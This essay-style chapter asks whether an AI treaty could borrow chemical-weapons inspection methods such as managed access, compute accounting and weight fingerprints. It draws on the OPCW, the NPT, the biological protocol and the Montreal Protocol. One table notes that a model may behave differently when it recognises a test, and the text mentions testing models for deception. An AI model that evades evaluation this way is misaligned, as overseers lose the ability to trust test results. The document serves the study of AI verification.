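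## Can treaties open private sites and use industry's help?

A government that does not want to rely on a company's word has to inspect its sites. International inspectors have been visiting private chemical factories since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that its 193 parties comply. Chemical companies feared that inspectors would steal their trade secrets, but they helped to design the inspections. An AI treaty would need similar help from AI companies, because few officials know what to look for inside a frontier developer.

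### Why a weapons ban had to cover ordinary factories

A factory does not need special equipment to make chemical weapons. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be converted into mustard agent in one step, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress. Satellite images cannot show what is in a factory's pipes, so a treaty limited to military sites would have left an easy way to cheat.

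The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants when the treaty opened for signature in 1993. Earlier arms control treaties had hardly affected private industry. The 1987 missile treaty gave Soviet inspectors access to two American factories, both run by defence contractors.

Data centres, which can serve customers or train a dangerous model, pose the same problem.

### How chemical companies took part in the talks

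After the First World War, American companies that had made poison gas lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 ban on its use. By 1978 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a complete ban. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred shaping a treaty to having one imposed on them. And after public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam, opposing a ban would have looked very bad.

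In 1989 a conference in Canberra brought together negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and companies with about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. An international industry group then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

The companies also let negotiators practise inspections. The American association held seven full trial inspections at chemical sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, and Australia reported on a trial of its own to the Conference on Disarmament in 1992. At a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the organisers asked a company engineer who did not know the plant to join the inspectors and spy. In two and a half days of looking at equipment and reading records, the engineer learned enough to save a competitor considerable time and money. This showed the companies what they had to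 hide, although a real inspector would probably have learned less, because the engineer had no other duties and was supervised less than the rest of the team.

In June 1991 the industry groups asked for wider inspections. The draft treaty focused on plants that handled certain listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The companies proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, so that foreign competitors would share the burden. The US government liked the idea at first, then worried about exposing secret military sites. Some developing countries also wanted fewer inspections. The final treaty went further than the earlier draft but not as far as the companies had asked.

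Companies do not always weaken a treaty. Chemical companies had a commercial interest in equal treatment, so they asked for better verification than governments would accept. They were also protecting themselves, and they still try to limit what the OPCW does. The ICCA, the chemical industry's world association, argues that some of the OPCW's safety work goes beyond its remit and can imply that the industry is "fundamentally unsafe".

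Companies advised on how to carry out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, but governments kept control because they decided what to ban and which sites to open. By contrast, a company that would have to follow the White House accord on AI circulated the first draft.

### From a declaration to an inspection report

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals. The more dangerous the chemical, the shorter the notice:

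| Type of site | Example of a chemical | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other large plants | Acetone | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains what happens at a British plant:

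1. The company reports its production to a government office called the national authority, which reports to the OPCW.
2. The OPCW chooses sites with a formula that considers their risk and when inspectors last visited.
3. A team of two to four inspectors usually flies in. British officials check their equipment and stay with them throughout.
4. The company briefs the inspectors, who then tour the site. They may look at laboratories, waste treatment and even the first-aid room, where unusual medicines could be a clue.
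5. The inspectors compare the company's records with its declaration. For listed chemicals, they check that the amounts bought, made, used and sold add up.
6. They write a draft report on site. The company can ask them to change sensitive passages, and officials make sure that the team has erased its hard drives before it leaves.

This procedure includes managed access, which lets a site protect trade secrets unrelated to the inspection while still answering the inspectors' question. Staff can cover a machine, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. They can also let the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random, so that the company does not have to open them all but cannot know in advance which one to clean up.

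If a company hides so much that inspectors cannot rule out a banned activity, they record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other party that the country may be breaking the treaty. The UK government can also prosecute a company that does not give inspectors enough access.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors to take as little confidential information as possible away from a plant. Where practicable, the organisation should store it in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

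The Indian delegation to the OPCW states in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that the organisation carried out 241 industrial inspections annually before the pandemic. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Inspectors reach only a small share of plants. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that 66 British organisations declared large plants in the "other" category, and inspectors visited three.

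Frontier AI would be easier to cover. If the world had 20 large training sites, 210 inspections a year would allow ten visits to each. The OPCW's verification budget for 2026 is about €33 million, far less than a single frontier data centre costs.

### How national law opens the gate

OPCW inspectors cannot force their way into a private factory. As with nuclear safeguards, the treaty binds the state, which passes a law that binds the company.

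In the United States, that law had to fit the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in, so Congress wrote a procedure into its 1998 law on the Convention. Under the U.S. Code, the government must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can go to a judge, who "shall promptly issue a warrant" if the government's affidavit meets the legal requirements. The government does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong. Wilfully refusing entry is unlawful.

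The Convention also lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. If an American owner refuses one, the U.S. Code requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that, under that standard, the accusing country might have to reveal secret intelligence to an American court.

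Congress added an exception allowing the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. American defence and intelligence agencies use frontier models, so a similar clause in an AI treaty could keep inspectors out of the most important sites.

Many countries have weaker laws or none. The OPCW (2026) counts 131 parties that report laws covering all the basic requirements, 36 that report partial laws, and 26 that have none or have not said. An AI treaty could begin with the few countries that host large data centres, but their laws would need to be ready when the treaty took effect.

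The Convention has a better record at declared factories than at hidden ones, because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The record in Syria, where the government itself had chemical weapons, is discouraging. In January 2026 inspectors went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo and found them gone. Officials said someone had destroyed them at a scrapyard a month earlier. An AI developer could delete a model or a training log much faster, so 12 hours' notice would be far too long unless tamper-proof records already existed.

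### West Germany and the "strategic points"

While governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West German companies were starting to sell reactors abroad. They feared that international inspectors, some from rival or communist countries, would copy their designs. American and British companies would not face the same inspections, because their countries could keep nuclear weapons.

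West German industry and the West German government wanted to limit inspectors to "strategic points", the few places in a plant where nuclear material has to pass and instruments can measure it. Engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre worked out how to do this. The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the idea, and the safeguards agreements of the 1970s normally limited routine inspections to those points and the plant's records. To answer complaints about unequal treatment, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civil plants to inspection as well.

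The compromise protected companies well. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, no country or plant operator had complained of a lost trade secret by 1993. But the compromise also limited what inspectors could see, which helped Iraq hide its weapons programme. The additional protocol of 1997 widened inspectors' access and let states use managed access to protect secrets.

An AI treaty that let inspectors see only the power supply and chips would repeat the 1970s bargain. Developers would accept it more readily, but inspectors would learn little about what a model could do.

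### Drug companies and the failed biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and refused to keep working on it.

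American drug companies had opposed the random visits. They accepted some inspections, and their trade association had backed the chemical treaty in 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. But biological products carry a special risk because a few cells on a swab can be enough to grow a company's valuable microbe, whereas a trace of a chemical does not reproduce. The draft would have let the host country limit what visitors saw, but this did not reassure the companies.

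Historians of the talks generally treat the companies as a contributing cause of the protocol's failure and the US government as the decisive one. US officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose American research on defences against germ weapons. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that some of this research was secret and came close to what the 1972 treaty bans. European drug companies had also been wary of visits, yet their governments supported the draft. Other countries, including China and Iran, disliked parts of the text and may have been content to let the United States take the blame.

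The episode suggests that companies may not be solely to blame when an AI treaty runs into trouble. A government that uses frontier models for spying or cyber operations has its own secrets in the developer's data centre, so it may find the company's objections convenient.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, then spent years disputing the evidence. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later. In March 1988, after a new scientific assessment, DuPont announced it would phase CFCs out.

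CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. The company expected it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also might have faced strict American rules that its European competitors would escape, so an international agreement looked better than American rules alone. The Montreal Protocol protected companies in member countries by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside it.

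Historians disagree about whether DuPont mainly wanted to sell CFC substitutes or feared regulation. The two motives are hard to separate, because DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded, and revived it when the threat returned. A government that waits for industry to find an alternative before it regulates may therefore wait a long time.

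### Would AI companies help?

Four conditions made companies more willing to help, though the chemical and ozone treaties did not meet them all equally:

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Biological protocol | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Many, but one association spoke for 90 per cent of American capacity | Hundreds of drug and biotechnology firms | Five American producers | About a dozen developers |
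| Substitutes | Companies had already stopped making weapons | Visits offered companies no new market | Expected within about five years | None for a frontier model |
| Equal burdens | Inspections in every member country | Western companies expected many of the visits | Cuts for all major producers, and trade limits on outsiders | Only if China and the United States both join |
| Fear of blame | Strong after Vietnam | Weak | Strong as the science improved | Growing |

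Negotiating with industry should be easier for AI than it was for chemicals because there are fewer firms. A negotiator could gather every frontier developer in one room, as the G7 nearly did at Evian. But the chemical companies had associations in many countries that took a joint position, and the American and Chinese AI developers have nothing similar.

The biggest problem is that AI developers have no substitute for training larger models. Monsanto could give up nerve gas without losing a customer, but a developer told to stop training larger models would lose its main way of competing. Whether companies will help therefore depends on what the treaty bans. A developer loses almost nothing by refusing to help someone make nerve gas. AI companies are likely to help with rules on testing, security and dangerous answers, and to fight limits on training.

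Equal burdens would matter at least as much to AI companies as they did to chemical ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that it had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, so American chemical companies can see that their Chinese rivals let inspectors in too. The threat of exclusion also helped win the chemical industry's support. The president of the American chemical association warned the Senate in 1997 that staying out of the treaty could cost "hundreds of millions in overseas sales", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. The threat of losing access to chips or the European market could put similar pressure on an AI developer.

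Fear of blame is harder to judge. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face embarrassed the company, but its customers did not leave. A disaster that the public clearly traced to one model would probably do more to change companies' minds, but a treaty agreed only after such a disaster would come late.

### Copied weights and remembered methods

An inspector who reads a temperature gauge in a chemical plant learns one detail of a process, and a competitor who obtained that detail would still need a factory, raw materials and people who know how to run it. But someone who copies an AI developer's weights has the finished product. The trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

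Such a theft would also defeat the purpose of the inspection, because the thief could train away the model's safeguards and use it for the attacks the treaty was meant to prevent.

Training methods are easier for an inspector to take away than model weights, because the inspector may be able to remember them. Erasing the inspector's laptop would not prevent this. If a new method halved the cost of a $1 billion training run, a rival who learned it would save $500 million on the first run. By comparison, a new pesticide in the early 1990s took an average of ten years and $25 million to develop and test.

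Developers should not exaggerate the risk that inspections will expose their secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that chemical inspections would add only slightly to industrial spying, since it is easier to hire or bribe an employee than to plant a spy among the inspectors. AI researchers often move between companies and take ideas with them, so many methods leak anyway. The argument is much weaker for model weights, which departing employees cannot carry in their heads.

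The same worry makes it hard to share safety techniques. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that more complex technologies required closer technical contact and more trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. An American developer could tell a Chinese one that it tests its models for deception without giving much away, but showing exactly how it runs those tests might reveal how it trains the models.

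### What inspectors could check without seeing the weights

In the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, so nobody had to open the missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no comparable measurement of whether a system will cause harm. They are right about harm, but inspectors could still answer some narrower questions:

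| Question | What inspectors could use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much training could the site have done? | Chip counts, electricity use and activity logs | They have to estimate how hard the chips worked |
| Is this the model that testers approved? | A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights file | Even a harmless update changes the code |
| Can the model help make a weapon? | Its answers to test questions, on the company's own machines | The model may behave differently if it recognises a test |
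| Could a thief copy it? | Access lists, limits on outgoing data, and break-in attempts by hired experts | The findings would be useful to a thief |

The fingerprint is useful because nobody can work out the weights from it. If the example company moved a copy of its unreleased model from Texas to the Gulf, inspectors could confirm that both sites held the same file by comparing fingerprints, without opening either copy. They would need to trust the machine that calculated the fingerprints, so both governments would want to examine it beforehand.

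Inspectors could check the amount of training with sums like those the chemical inspectors use. Suppose the Texas site has 50,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of that speed. In 30 days they perform about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The company declares 3 × 10^25 for training and 1.5 × 10^25 for serving customers, which leaves about 7 × 10^24 unexplained. That is more than DeepSeek is thought to have used to train R1. But if the chips ran at 35 per cent, they performed only about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which matches the company's declaration.

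Inspectors would need to count the chips and get reliable logs from them. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips could regularly save a record of the model they were training, which inspectors could check against the developer's account. A sealed computer could repeat a small part of the training and report only whether the results matched, which could keep the weights and the method secret. Nobody has yet shown that this would work at a frontier site whose owner was trying to cheat.

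### Weapons experts who answer to the company

AI companies are already hiring people to do some of this work. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) describes an Anthropic advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and powerful explosives. The manager would design tests of what Claude can do in these areas and respond when users' questions become alarming. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job.

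Sofi compares these specialists to arms control inspectors, except that they answer to a company that can overrule or dismiss them. The OPCW has the relevant expertise and wants to work with AI companies, but cannot make them submit their tests. Sofi wants to require developers to send their evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body qualified to judge them.

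The concern is sound, but most of the missing authority would have to come from national governments. The OPCW has no direct power over chemical companies either. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to assist anyone "in any way" in making chemical weapons, and requires them to apply its bans to people and companies under their jurisdiction. This probably doesn't oblige governments to test AI models, but the United States or China could require such tests by law without waiting for other countries to amend the treaty.

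Sending full results to the OPCW would also be awkward, because a list of models that can help make nerve gas would be valuable to a terrorist or a hostile government. The OPCW might receive only a summary, with the developer keeping the details locked up at its own site, as one American company did with sensitive documents during a trial chemical inspection. Governments have begun to connect AI and chemical security. In June 2025 the OPCW and China held a workshop on the two subjects in Shanghai, the organisation's first training programme on AI.

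### A trial inspection at a willing developer

The best way to test whether AI inspections can work would be to repeat the Monsanto exercise at a frontier developer. Inspectors from several countries would spend a few days at a training site under managed access. One of them, an engineer from a competing company, would secretly try to learn as much as possible about the developer's methods. The developer would use a dummy weights file so that a successful theft would do no damage.

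The trial should also test whether inspectors could detect cheating, which the spying exercise at Luling did not. A few of the developer's staff could start an undeclared training run or swap the approved model for another, and the inspectors would try to detect this. The organisers could then repeat the exercise, giving the inspectors more or less access.

If the inspectors caught most of the cheating while the spy learned little, developers would find it hard to argue that secrecy rules out a treaty. If the inspectors succeeded only when the spy also learned the company's best methods, governments would need better sealed computers or have to settle for counting chips. It would be worse if the inspectors failed even with full access, because companies' cooperation could not make up for the missing technology.

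Britain would be well suited to host a trial inspection. It has held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW, and its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. An American developer might readily agree to a first trial with British inspectors. The result would be more convincing to other governments if a Chinese developer then held a trial too, and if each company let an engineer from the other act the part of a spy during its trial.
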